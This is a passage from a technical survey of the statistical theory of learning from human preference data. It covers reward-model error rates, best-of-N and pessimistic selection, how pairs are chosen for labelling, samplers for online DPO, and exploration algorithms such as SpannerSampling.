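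Published bounds have the same structure. For a reward that is linear in d parameters, *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the parameter error by a quantity of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid on the data. This improves on a bound by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan that also divides by a minimum slope. For nonlinear rewards, the newer bound removes a term from the earlier one that doesn't shrink with more labels, provided that the compared pairs are varied enough and n is large enough. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) also has an exponential factor in its bound, for a setting where every item has its own score and no features connect the items.

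A worst-case factor can be far too pessimistic for a dataset in which most pairs from π_ref have small gaps, because most labels then fall where the sigmoid is steep. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, therefore drop the usual assumption that all winning probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and express the error through the Fisher information of the comparisons the learner made. Li and Xu do the same for rewards with features. Above a certain sample size, the error in their analysis depends on the information summed over all directions rather than on the single worst-measured direction.

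With few labels, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. At Δ = 5, 100 labels on a pair are unanimous about half the time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so no finite value maximizes it. Developers can cap the rewards or penalize large values, but Li and Xu point out that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of the cap or penalty. With a cap at R_max, the estimated gap would be R_max whether the true gap was 5 or 10.

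### Substituting into the best-of-N guarantees

Substituting the maximum-likelihood bound for ε_RM into the theorems of Huang and colleagues gives rates in n, though neither source states these rates as a theorem. Here L denotes log(|𝓡|/δ), and the rates omit constants and other logarithms.

For best-of-N with the best choice of N, regret in expected true reward is of order (R_max·C·ε_RM²)^(1/3), which becomes

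(R_max·C·exp(2·R_max)·L/n)^(1/3).

For InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, regret is of order √(C·ε_RM²), which becomes

exp(R_max)·√(C·L/n).

Regret therefore falls as n^(−1/3) for tuned best-of-N and as n^(−1/2) with pessimism. Halving it takes eight times as many labels for best-of-N and four times as many with pessimism. In the earlier example with C = 4, reducing ε_RM from 0.01 to 0.001 would take 100 times as many labels. The bound for pessimism would fall from 0.06 to 0.006, but the bound for best-of-N would fall only from 0.23 to 0.057. Tuned best-of-N also achieves n^(−1/2) if uniform coverage C_∞ is small.

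More labels also justify more computation, because a better reward model can be used safely on a larger sample. The best N grows in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of labels, so it roughly doubles when there are eight times as many labels. The number of draws required for pessimism grows in proportion to √n.

The selection theorems hold for a single prompt, while a label budget normally covers many prompts with one pair each. The rates for average regret stay the same if the learner uses the same N or β for every prompt. With N or β fixed, and ignoring logarithms, the best-of-N bound depends on a prompt's own error through ε_RM, and the pessimism bound depends on it through both ε_RM and ε_RM². Averaged over prompts, ε_RM² is the overall mean squared error, and ε_RM is at most its square root. Apart from differences in coverage between prompts, the overall error therefore limits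 the average bound even if the reward model is poor on some prompts, but this doesn't protect a user who asks about one of the poorly covered prompts.

Pairwise labels don't change the exponents of n. A learner that fits r̂ by least squares to n noisy readings from a reward oracle also gets ε_RM² of order 1/n, and hence the same n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2) rates, but it avoids the exponential factor. For rewards between 0 and 1 in Bradley–Terry units, the exponential factor hardly matters, because even the largest gap takes only 510 labels to measure instead of 400. For rewards between 0 and 10, it can dominate the bound. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* argues that large ranges are common in language-model applications because one response is often clearly better than another, as when a question has a single correct answer.

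Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) achieve the faster rate without selection at inference time. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they build the χ² penalty into training through a one-line change to DPO. Their guarantee likewise depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, rather than every policy.

### How fast the ordering improves

A learner that optimizes win rate needs a small pairwise error ε_pw but doesn't need accurate reward gaps. Sriraman and Block give no rate at which ε_pw falls with the number of labels. They expect ε_pw to be far below ε_RM² when labels are limited, because the worst-case relation between the two errors under Bradley–Terry is exponential in the largest reward.

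The bound on predicted probabilities supports this expectation. To misorder a pair, r̂ has to put P̂ on the wrong side of one half, which requires an error of at least |P* − ½|. If all pairs of different responses have reward gaps of at least γ, then

ε_pw ≤ E[(P̂ − P*)²]/(σ(γ) − ½)² ≤ constant · L/(n·(σ(γ) − ½)²).

This falls as 1/n and has no exponential factor, because no step of the argument converts probabilities into rewards. With γ = 1, the multiplier on L/n is about 19. The corresponding multiplier for ε_RM² at R_max = 10, using the smallest slope, is nearly 500 million.

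Real responses include many near ties, and these slow the rate down. Suppose that the share of pairs with P* within t of one half is at most proportional to t. Then we can count all pairs inside that band as misordered, apply the bound above to the rest, and choose the best t. The resulting bound on ε_pw falls only as n^(−1/3). Substituting both versions into the win-rate guarantee for tuned best-of-N, which is of order √(C·ε_pw), completes the list:

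| Method and objective | Condition | Rate in n | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned best-of-N, expected reward | small C | n^(−1/3) | exp(2·R_max/3) |
| Tuned best-of-N, expected reward | small C_∞ | n^(−1/2) | exp(R_max) |
| Pessimism, expected reward | small C | n^(−1/2) | exp(R_max) |
| Tuned best-of-N, win rate | small C, all gaps at least γ | n^(−1/2) | none |
| Tuned best-of-N, win rate | small C, near ties as above | n^(−1/6) | none |

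The last row is probably too pessimistic because it comes from a crude argument that allows the errors in r̂ to be concentrated on the pairs where a small error reverses the order. If the errors in P̂ were all of similar size, ε_pw would fall as n^(−1/2) and regret as n^(−1/4). But the row does reflect a real property of ε_pw, which penalizes reversing a near tie as much as reversing a large gap.

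When the learner can label one pair repeatedly, the chance of misordering it falls much faster than any of these rates. At a gap of 1, the majority of 23 labels is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 45 labels is wrong only 0.05% of the time. Going from 23 to 45 labels reduces the standard error of the measured gap by less than a third. A reward model spreads its labels over many pairs, so this exponential improvement doesn't automatically apply to it.

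Several papers study the role of the gaps without establishing the rate for ε_pw. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that annotators have clear preferences on most pairs, and derives regret bounds that tighten as those preferences become clearer. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering a reward model's squared error also lowers an upper bound on its misordering, but it doesn't establish how quickly the misordering itself falls.

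*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests the effect of reward gaps by comparing learning from the original rewards with learning from evenly spaced rewards in the same order. Even spacing makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The evenly spaced rewards led to substantially higher ordering accuracy when labels were few, and the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. The advantage was largest on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest original gaps, as expected from the argument about near ties.

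If only the order matters, the learner needn't estimate preference probabilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes training for "order consistency", the agreement between the model's ordering and the annotators' choices, and proves that high agreement implies a mostly correct ordering under the true reward. The learner can therefore use any accurate classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated. Best-of-N and the top-fraction sampler can use such a model unchanged, but InferenceTimePessimism can't, because it relies on the gaps between scores, and training only for order doesn't make those gaps reliable.

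## Using best-of-N to choose which pairs to label

Drawing both responses in a pair from π_ref wastes labels when good responses are rare. In the example with three programs, fewer than one pair in ten contains program c, the best program, so few labels show how good it is. If one response in each pair is instead the best of 16 draws, that response is program c 56% of the time.

Best-versus-random pairs match the best of N candidates with a random other candidate, and best-versus-worst pairs match it with the worst. What a model learns from these pairs depends on what selects the best candidate and what provides the label.

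### Selecting a pair and labelling it

Pukdee and colleagues assume an oracle that always identifies the best candidate, though finding the worst one may take a second query. In practice, a learned reward model often replaces the oracle. *BEACON* (2025), for example, draws between 3 and 16 responses per prompt and scores them with a fixed reward model. It then takes the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, without a human label.

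A developer could also use the scores only to select the pair and ask an annotator which response is better. The reward model learns a different reward under each approach. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the preference probability in the data and the one the reward model predicts. Each pair's weight is how often it appears.

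If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, selecting pairs by score changes only how much each pair counts in training. Annotators still prefer program c to program b 62% of the time, and with enough labels the reward model learns the true gap of 0.5. If the oracle's choice is used as the label, c wins every time, and the reward model can't learn the size of the gap from the data.

Best-of-N can pick a response that r̂ overrates. If r̂ also labels the pair, training reinforces the error, whereas an annotator would probably correct it.

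### The reward that training recovers

If the oracle's choice is the label, the analysis is easiest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from π_ref, independent of the N candidates. Pukdee and colleagues use this case as a reference for the practical schemes.

Let π_N be the output distribution of best-of-N. The data contain y as chosen and y′ as rejected with probability proportional to π_N(y|x)·π_ref(y′|x), and the reverse with probability proportional to π_N(y′|x)·π_ref(y|x). Among the pairs made up of these two responses, the share in which y is chosen is therefore

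σ( log[π_N(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[π_N(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] ).

This has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, so unrestricted training with unlimited data recovers

r_N(x,y) = log[π_N(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x).

When every response has a small probability, the ratio is N·F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is the quantile of y under π_ref, so the induced reward is (N−1)·log F(y) plus a constant. For a finite set of responses without ties, the exact ratio is the sum of F(y)^(N−1−j)·F⁻(y)^j for j from 0 to N−1, where F⁻(y) is the probability of drawing a strictly worse response. Both F and F⁻ rise with the true reward, so r_N ranks responses in the same order as r*.

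The gaps between rewards don't survive, as the three programs show:

| Gap | True reward | Induced, N = 2 | Induced, N = 4 | Induced, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 0.30 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 5.91 |
| c over b | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.86 |

The true gap is larger between c and b than between b and a, but the induced gap is smaller at every N. The induced gaps would stay the same if c's true reward were 0.51 instead of 1.0.

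The oracle makes no errors, so a pair is reversed only when the fresh draw beats the best of N. With continuous scores, this happens in one of every N + 1 pairs on average. For two particular responses, how often it happens depends on their probabilities and ranks under π_ref, not on the reward gap between them.

Training a policy on r_N amounts to imitating best-of-N. Substituting r_N into the closed form for the KL-regularized optimum gives exactly π_N when β = 1. For any other β, if scores are continuous, it gives the output distribution of best-of-M, where M = 1 + (N−1)/β. A developer who builds pairs with N = 4 and trains with β = 0.1 is therefore aiming for best-of-31.

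If the rejected response is the worst of N separate draws, the induced reward becomes (N−1)·log[F(y)/(1−F(y))] plus a constant, again for small probabilities. This makes the reward gaps between top-ranked responses much wider. At N = 4, the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is 7.2, compared with 0.29 when the rejected response is an ordinary draw.

### Why the practical schemes fit no Bradley–Terry reward

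In real best-versus-random and best-versus-worst data, both responses come from the same N candidates. The chosen response is always the better one, so every pair has a preference probability of exactly 1. No finite reward gap produces that probability, so the result depends on whatever limits the rewards, as with the unanimous labels in the previous section.

Suppose a reward model is trained on best-versus-random pairs with N = 4, and its scores for the three programs can differ by at most 2. Pairs of b over a are about ten times as common as pairs of c over b, so the loss is lowest when b and c both get the maximum score. The best program, c, then scores the same as the second best, b, even though every label is correct. Once the scores can differ by more than about 3, c scores higher than b.

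Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical schemes approach the independent ones as N grows. For a convex class of reward functions bounded by a constant B, the mean squared difference in reward gaps is at most of order 1/(N−1) for best-versus-random pairs and ρ^N for best-versus-worst pairs, where ρ < 1.

These bounds are of little use for language models. In the proof, ρ is at least 1 − p, where p is the probability of the single best or single worst response, whichever is smaller. If p is one in a million, ρ^16 is above 0.9999. The gaps in r_N also grow in proportion to N, so a class with a fixed B can't contain r_N once N is large enough. The practical schemes then approach the best fit within the class, which may differ from the formula above.

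### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues explain the effect of N on learning through two quantities. One is a pair's margin, the gap between its two induced rewards. With a larger margin, the learned reward can be less accurate and still order the pair correctly. When the rejected response is an independent draw, the margin is N·log[F(y)/F(y′)] plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. The margin therefore grows fastest for pairs with a large "between mass", the paper's term for the share of π_ref's responses that fall between the two.

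Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. Let P be the distribution of training pairs and Q the distribution of test pairs. For two reward functions f and g, compare how much their reward gaps differ on each:

λ(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all f and g in the class, of E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_Q[(Δf − Δg)²],

where Δf is the gap that f assigns to a pair. If λ is small, a reward function can fit the training pairs almost perfectly and still be badly wrong on the test pairs.

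Changing N changes which programs meet in the data:

| Pair | Random, N = 4 | Random, N = 64 | Worst, N = 4 | Worst, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 72.7% | 2.9% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| c over b | 7.2% | 25.5% | 0.6% | almost never |
| c over a | 20.1% | 71.5% | 24.0% | 96.2% |

When N is large, best-versus-random pairs compare the best response with all the others but rarely compare the others with each other. With best-versus-worst pairs, nearly all the pairs compare the same two responses, the best and the worst, and at N = 64 only about one pair in 10^33 compares b with c. A larger N doesn't always reduce coverage, though, since best-versus-random pairs compare b with c more often at N = 64 than at N = 4.

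For the independent schemes, Pukdee and colleagues prove lower bounds on connectivity that shrink exponentially with N. Their upper bounds don't shrink to zero, so the theorems don't establish how far connectivity falls. In their measurements on synthetic and real data, connectivity fell as N grew.

They combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. For an independent rejected response, accuracy is at least

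Pr_Q( |log[F(y)/F(y′)]| ≥ k + M/N ) − D·Comp(n)/(N²·k²·λ)

for every k > 0. M and D are constants, and Comp(n) measures estimation error and falls as the number of pairs n grows. The N² in the denominator reflects larger margins, and λ reflects connectivity. With few pairs, Comp(n) is large and a larger N can help. With many pairs, there is less error left to reduce.

But Comp(n) also contains a factor of one over the sigmoid's slope at a gap of 2B, and B must be large enough for the class to contain r_N, as the theorem requires. For the three programs, going from N = 4 to N = 16 multiplies N² by 16 and, with the smallest B that fits r_N, multiplies the slope factor by about 180. The advice to use a large N when labels are scarce therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

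### Experiments on N and the base distribution

In the synthetic experiment, a small neural network supplied the true reward for 16 items, and each rejected item was an independent draw. With few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The researchers then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the true reward. When pairs were few, larger N again helped, and best-versus-worst beat best-versus-random. With many pairs the differences mostly disappeared, but N = 2 never overtook larger N. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all responses.

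In one comparison, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The second dataset needed half as many generated responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768. Pukdee and colleagues draw two rules from such results:

- When preference labels are scarce, use a larger N.
- When labels are cheap, use a smaller N and spend the savings on more pairs.

The first rule depends on what counts as a label. The paper gives ⌈log₂ N⌉ as the maximum number of comparisons a tournament needs to find the best of N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout, which takes N − 1 comparisons. With only a comparison oracle, the dataset with N = 16 would take 2,048 × 15 = 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the one with N = 2. A larger N saves annotation work only if choosing from N candidates takes much less effort than N − 1 separate comparisons. That is plausible for images,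 which a person can scan together, but less so for 16 long answers.

Their remaining rule is that a developer who can change the distribution that generates the candidates should put more probability on responses that score between those the reward model will later have to tell apart. To test this, they made responses in chosen score ranges more or less common, then trained on 512 best-versus-random pairs with N = 4.

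On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially. This fits a test that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones, since mediocre answers lie between them. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy. The test pairs there compared correct answers, which scored around 25 on average, with plausible wrong ones, which scored around 15, and the model's responses were already concentrated near 25. On UltraFeedback, adding responses from the middle or top of the range hurt, but the reason was less clear from the score distributions. The rule also requires knowing in advance which comparisons will matter.

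### Samplers for online DPO

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly a policy learns from them. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse this for online DPO with a finite set of responses. DPO treats β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the policy's implicit reward for y. At the KL-regularized optimum, gaps in implicit reward equal gaps in true reward, so they measure error by the difference between the two. They compare three samplers:

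| Sampler | How it draws pairs | Bound on error after T updates | Bound at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Both responses uniformly at random | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Reward-guided mixture | Some uniform pairs; in others, one response with probability proportional to exp(r*) and the other to exp(−r*) | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Policy-guided mixture | The same, with implicit reward in place of r* | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

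Uniform sampling shrinks the error bound by a constant factor at each update, while the mixtures roughly square it. Uniform sampling would need 29 updates to guarantee the error that the policy-guided mixture guarantees after five. Uniform sampling never improves faster than geometrically on a constructed problem with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, so its slower guarantee isn't just the result of a loose proof.

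The advantage comes from cancelling the slope of the sigmoid. DPO's gradient compares preference probabilities, so near the optimum an error in a pair's reward gap counts in proportion to the slope σ′(Δ) at the true gap Δ. Errors on pairs with large gaps therefore shrink more slowly. The reward-guided mixture draws each pair with weight

2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ) = 1/σ′(Δ),

which corrects all gaps at the same rate. With the right learning rate, one update removes the whole first-order error and leaves only a term proportional to its square.

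The reward-guided mixture isn't usable in practice, since it needs the true reward r*, which the learner is trying to find. The policy-guided version replaces r* with quantities the learner can compute, and its bound is only slightly worse.

These rates are per update, not per label. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate adjustable parameter for each response, a policy that starts at π_ref, and exact gradients. An exact gradient requires the exact preference probability for every pair the sampler can draw, and a finite number of labels can only estimate these probabilities. Limiting rewards to this range also keeps the reweighting mild, since a pair with a reward gap of 1 gets only 27% more weight than a tied pair. A pair with a gap of 10 would get about 5,500 times the weight of a tied pair.

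Noise limits how accurate the policy can become. If the scaled gradient has random noise of size s, with s below 1/576, both mixtures reach a root-mean-square error of at most 14s after about log(1/s) updates. The policy-guided version must also discard some pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart. If averaging m labels reduces s in proportion to 1/√m, meeting the condition takes on the order of 576² (about 330,000) labels per update. Shi and colleagues prove no matching limit for uniform sampling with noise, so the theory doesn't establish that the mixtures keep their advantage, although they did in the simulations.

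Sampling uniformly from all possible texts would produce gibberish, so the practical algorithm starts from the current policy, π. Some pairs are two draws from π. In the rest, the first response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2)·π_ref^(−1/2), which exaggerates the changes made by training. The second comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1/2)·π_ref^(1/2), which partly undoes those changes. The algorithm approximates these two distributions by combining the scores that π and π_ref give each next token.

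They interpret best-versus-worst pairs as an approximation to the guided part of the reward-guided mixture. The analogy is loose because best-of-N depends only on the order of rewards, while exp(r*) depends on their size. Such pairs also leave out the mixture's uniform part. Under their formula for the mixing ratio, the uniform part should supply about 39% of the data when the maximum reward gap is 1. The formula justifies leaving it out only when gaps are so large that labels are nearly certain.

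Tests of the practical algorithm used two datasets, and a reward model both supplied the preference probabilities and judged the results. After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, the algorithm's win rate against the original model was 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for drawing both responses from the current policy and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On the other dataset, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO therefore came from using fresh responses, and on the second dataset the algorithm's extra gain over drawing both responses from the current policy was smaller than the variation between runs. The reported results don't include best-versus-worst pairs.

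### Large or small reward gaps

Earlier studies disagreed on which pairs to train on. Some favoured pairs with a large gap in the reward model's scores, and others favoured pairs with a small gap in the policy's implicit reward. These rules conflict when, for example, both gaps are large.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the rules by subtracting the size of the implicit gap from the size of the reward model's gap. A pair scores high when the reward model's gap is large and the policy's implicit gap is still small. DPO's gradient partly supports this, because it weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the implicit gap in favour of the preferred response. At m = 5 the weight is 0.007, so the policy learns almost nothing from that pair.

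Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models were trained on the 40% of existing datasets that each rule ranked highest. All three rules beat a random 40%, and the combined rule did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

Ignoring the signs of the gaps was important because the reward model can mislabel pairs. In one pair, it preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The difference between the signed gaps is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so ranking by it would have put this mislabelled pair near the top of the list. The difference between the absolute gaps is only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, ranking by absolute gaps also skips pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and could learn the most.

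They also prove that always picking the pair with the largest error in its implicit gap takes fewer than half as many DPO updates as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, if each uses its best learning rate. Finding that pair requires the true reward, and the theorem does not account for label errors.

Pairing the best response with the worst may not give the best results. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that results improved as the chosen response got better, but that the rejected response should score about two standard deviations below the mean. Its recipe takes the best of all n samples as chosen and the lowest of five random samples as rejected. For normally distributed rewards, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected responses will usually score higher than the paper's own finding recommends.

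The preference labels in these selection experiments came from reward models, which are less likely to misorder a pair when their scores are far apart. This reason for preferring large gaps is weaker if a human annotator labels each pair. The annotator will almost certainly agree with the reward model when it is right about a large gap, so the label adds little, but if the model has overrated a response, the label can expose a serious error. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish these cases, so choosing pairs for paid human labeling also requires an estimate of the uncertainty in r̂, which is the basis of optimistic pair selection.

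## Exploration with a reward oracle

Selecting pairs carefully helps only if the candidates include responses worth comparing. When good responses are rare, the learner has to find one before it can learn much from feedback. Foster and colleagues study the resources this search requires when the learner has a reward oracle. Such a learner doesn't have to infer rewards from annotators' choices, so the main remaining difficulty is the search.

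### Counting scores and draws separately

In their protocol, the learner receives a series of prompts. For each prompt, it can submit up to N responses, or none, to the reward oracle and gets a reward for each. It can use earlier rewards to choose each response. At the end it must output a policy whose regret in the KL-regularized objective J_β is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Two totals measure a learner's resource use. T_data is the number of reward queries, and T_comp is the number of responses the learner samples. Best-of-N with a test suite scores every response it samples, so the two totals are equal. If a learner instead sampled 1,000 programs, discarded those that resembled programs it had already tested, and ran the tests on the remaining five, T_comp would be 1,000 and T_data would be 5.

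The learner samples through one of two oracles. The weak oracle draws only from π_ref, while the strong oracle draws from any policy in the learner's class. The main results are for the class of linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where φ(x,y) is a list of d numbers that describe the response, called its features, and θ holds a weight for each feature. The class is a simplified model of training only the last layer of a network. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the KL-regularized optimum belongs to the class. The learner sees a response's features only after drawing that response.

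### Why passive sampling fails

Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy and submits both, so T_comp = T_data. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and π_ref produces the good response with probability 0.001. At two draws per round, it takes about 500 rounds, or 1,000 reward queries, to see that response once. Until then every reward is 0. The reward-based version of DPO fits differences in reward, and π_ref already fits zero differences perfectly, so no other policy fits the data better.

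This matters less at larger β, because the rare response is less valuable to find. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy returns the good response 96% of the time, uniform coverage C_∞ is 957, and π_ref has a regret of 0.31. At β = 0.2, those values fall to 13%, 129, and 0.03. In general, C_∞ is at most exp(R_max/β), because the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability under π_ref by at most that much.

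For a fixed accuracy and a small fixed number of features, online DPO can need a T_data of at least order

min{C_∞, exp(R_max/β)}.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves a similar result for pairwise labels, with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, with constant probability, has regret of at least 1/8 in every round up to round ½·exp(1/(8β)). That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. A learner that deliberately submitted the untried response could compare the two from the start.

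The factor exp(R_max/β) comes from rare responses, not label noise. In the example with probability 0.001, the oracle's rewards are exact, but online DPO still needs many samples before the rare response appears. Pairwise feedback adds a separate factor of exp(R_max) through the sigmoid, which doesn't depend on β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, exp(R_max) is about 2.7 and exp(R_max/β) is about 485 million.

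### Why every algorithm needs the draws

Active exploration, as in XPO, can make T_data small even when π_ref has poor coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that it can't make T_comp small in this case. Any algorithm in their framework, even one with the strong oracle, can need on the order of min{C_∞, exp(R_max/β)} draws. The formal theorem sets R_max = 1, has half this exponent, and requires many features. An algorithm can avoid this many draws only by submitting a constant fraction of all possible responses to the reward oracle, which is infeasible for text.

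In the proof, one response, y*, has reward 1 and feature vector θ*. All other responses have reward 0 and a feature vector of zero. The reference policy produces y* with a small probability and a default response otherwise. The learner does not know y* or θ*.

One option is to draw from π_ref until y* appears, which takes about C_∞ draws. The other is to draw from a π_θ meant to make y* more likely. Switching to π_θ multiplies the odds of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), so it helps only if θ points roughly toward θ*, and the default response contains no information about that direction.

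Suppose β = 0.05, d = 8,000, and π_ref produces y* once in 22,000 draws. A random unit vector θ has an inner product with θ* above 0.05 with probability at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Otherwise, the odds of y* grow by a factor of at most about 2.7. Guessing directions is therefore hardly any faster than drawing from π_ref.

### How SpannerSampling explores

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, accepts the cost in draws and keeps the number of reward queries small. It needs only the weak oracle. The first phase builds a "spanner", a small set of pairs whose features represent those of the responses that matter:

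1. Take a prompt and draw a pair of responses from π_ref.
2. Compute the difference in features, v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), and the pair's novelty, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The matrix Σ starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by vvᵀ for every pair added to the spanner.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold ν, query both rewards, add the pair, and move on to the next prompt. Otherwise, discard the pair without a query and draw another, up to a fixed limit.

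Novelty measures how uncertain the reward gap of a new pair is, given the pairs scored so far. Suppose v always has length 1 and lies along one of ten perpendicular directions, and Σ starts as the identity. After n scored pairs in one direction, the next pair in that direction has novelty 1/√(1+n). With ν = 0.1, the algorithm stops scoring pairs in a direction after 99. It therefore scores at most 990 pairs in total, however many it draws.

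In the example with probability 0.001, suppose that all the bad responses have the same features. A pair of bad responses then has v = 0, so the algorithm discards it. Finding the good response still takes about 500 pairs, but with a low enough threshold, the algorithm makes its first reward queries on the first pair that contains it. Online DPO would have made about 1,000 queries by then. Best-of-N also draws many responses and keeps few, but it keeps those with the highest scores, while the spanner phase keeps the most novel pairs before querying their rewards.

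The second phase collects rewards for responses that look promising:

1. Fit θ by least squares to all the reward differences observed so far.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a comparison response y₂ from π_ref.
3. Draw y₁ with probability proportional to π_ref(y₁|x)·exp(g/β), where g is the estimated reward gap between y₁ and y₂. If the pair's novelty exceeds ν, set g to 0.
4. Query both rewards, add the pair to the dataset, and repeat.

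The algorithm returns a policy from a randomly chosen round of this phase.

Step 3 uses extra draws to tilt π_ref towards responses with high estimated rewards. Like InferenceTimePessimism, it uses rejection sampling, but its weights are exponential, so overestimating a reward gap can make the number of draws enormous.

The novelty rule prevents this. The threshold ν equals β divided by a bound on the error in θ. The estimated gap on any pair below the threshold is therefore off by at most β, and its weight is off by a factor of at most e. For most prompts, the tilted policy then raises a response's probability by a factor of at most a constant times C_∞, so each sample takes on the order of C_∞ draws, ignoring logarithmic factors.

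### What the guarantee costs

When ε is at most β, the bounds are, without constants and logarithms,

T_data ≈ R_max²·d²/(β·ε) and T_comp ≈ C_∞·(R_max²/β²)·T_data².

Coverage affects only the number of draws. T_data grows as 1/ε, while earlier bounds, including XPO's, grow as 1/ε². The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes the main part of the regret proportional to the squared error in reward gaps, divided by β.

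The number of draws is still very large. With R_max = 1, d = 10, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and C_∞ = 1,000, the formulas give 100,000 reward queries and 10¹⁵ draws, while the lower bound on draws is at most of order 1,000. Foster and colleagues call the algorithm efficient because the numbers of queries and draws are polynomial in these quantities, and they leave open whether a better polynomial is possible.

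The returned policy also takes a lot of compute to use, because it is a sampling procedure rather than a set of weights and needs on the order of C_∞ draws for each answer. With the constants in the pseudocode and 100,000 rounds in the second phase, C_∞ = 1,000 means about 3 million draws per answer. The algorithm also requires C_∞ as an input, and nobody knows its value for a real model.

The bound on reward queries depends on having few features. If every response had its own feature, almost every new pair would be novel, and the algorithm would have to score nearly everything it drew. Foster and colleagues expect the idea of finding representative responses to carry over to other models, but the definition of novelty would have to change.

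For long responses, C_∞ can be huge. If the optimum doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is over a billion, while the ratio for each token is only 2. A variant called MTSS explores token by token, working backwards from the last token and collecting informative partial responses. The number of draws it needs is polynomial in the token-level ratio. The reward oracle still scores only complete responses. However, MTSS assumes that the optimum is a linear softmax policy at every token, which linear rewards don't guarantee. Its other requirements are much higher than SpannerSampling's, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

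### Why changing the training loss isn't enough

A simpler approach is to change online DPO's loss to encourage exploration. XPO does this, and also draws one response in each pair from π_ref instead of the current policy. But its loss isn't convex, so finding the best parameters may be hard.

Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if it submits only responses drawn from policies in its class. Any method that fits a policy in the class by minimizing a loss and then submits that policy's responses is proper. Online DPO and XPO are proper, since π_ref also belongs to the class (at θ = 0). SpannerSampling isn't, because it truncates uncertain reward gaps and discards draws before querying their rewards.

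If the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no proper algorithm for linear softmax policies can be efficient in both reward queries and running time in the worst case. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. The result holds even if the running time may be polynomial in exp(1/β), which is enough for SpannerSampling when R_max = 1.

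The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Each response represents a clause, and θ* represents an assignment of true and false values that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A policy π_θ almost always returns a null response unless θ also satisfies many clauses, so a proper learner has to solve the logic problem approximately before it draws anything informative. It could keep drawing from π_ref, but then it would have to query the reward of every null response, whereas SpannerSampling can discard these without a query.

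This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that XPO's loss is hard to minimize on actual language models.

### What pairwise labels change

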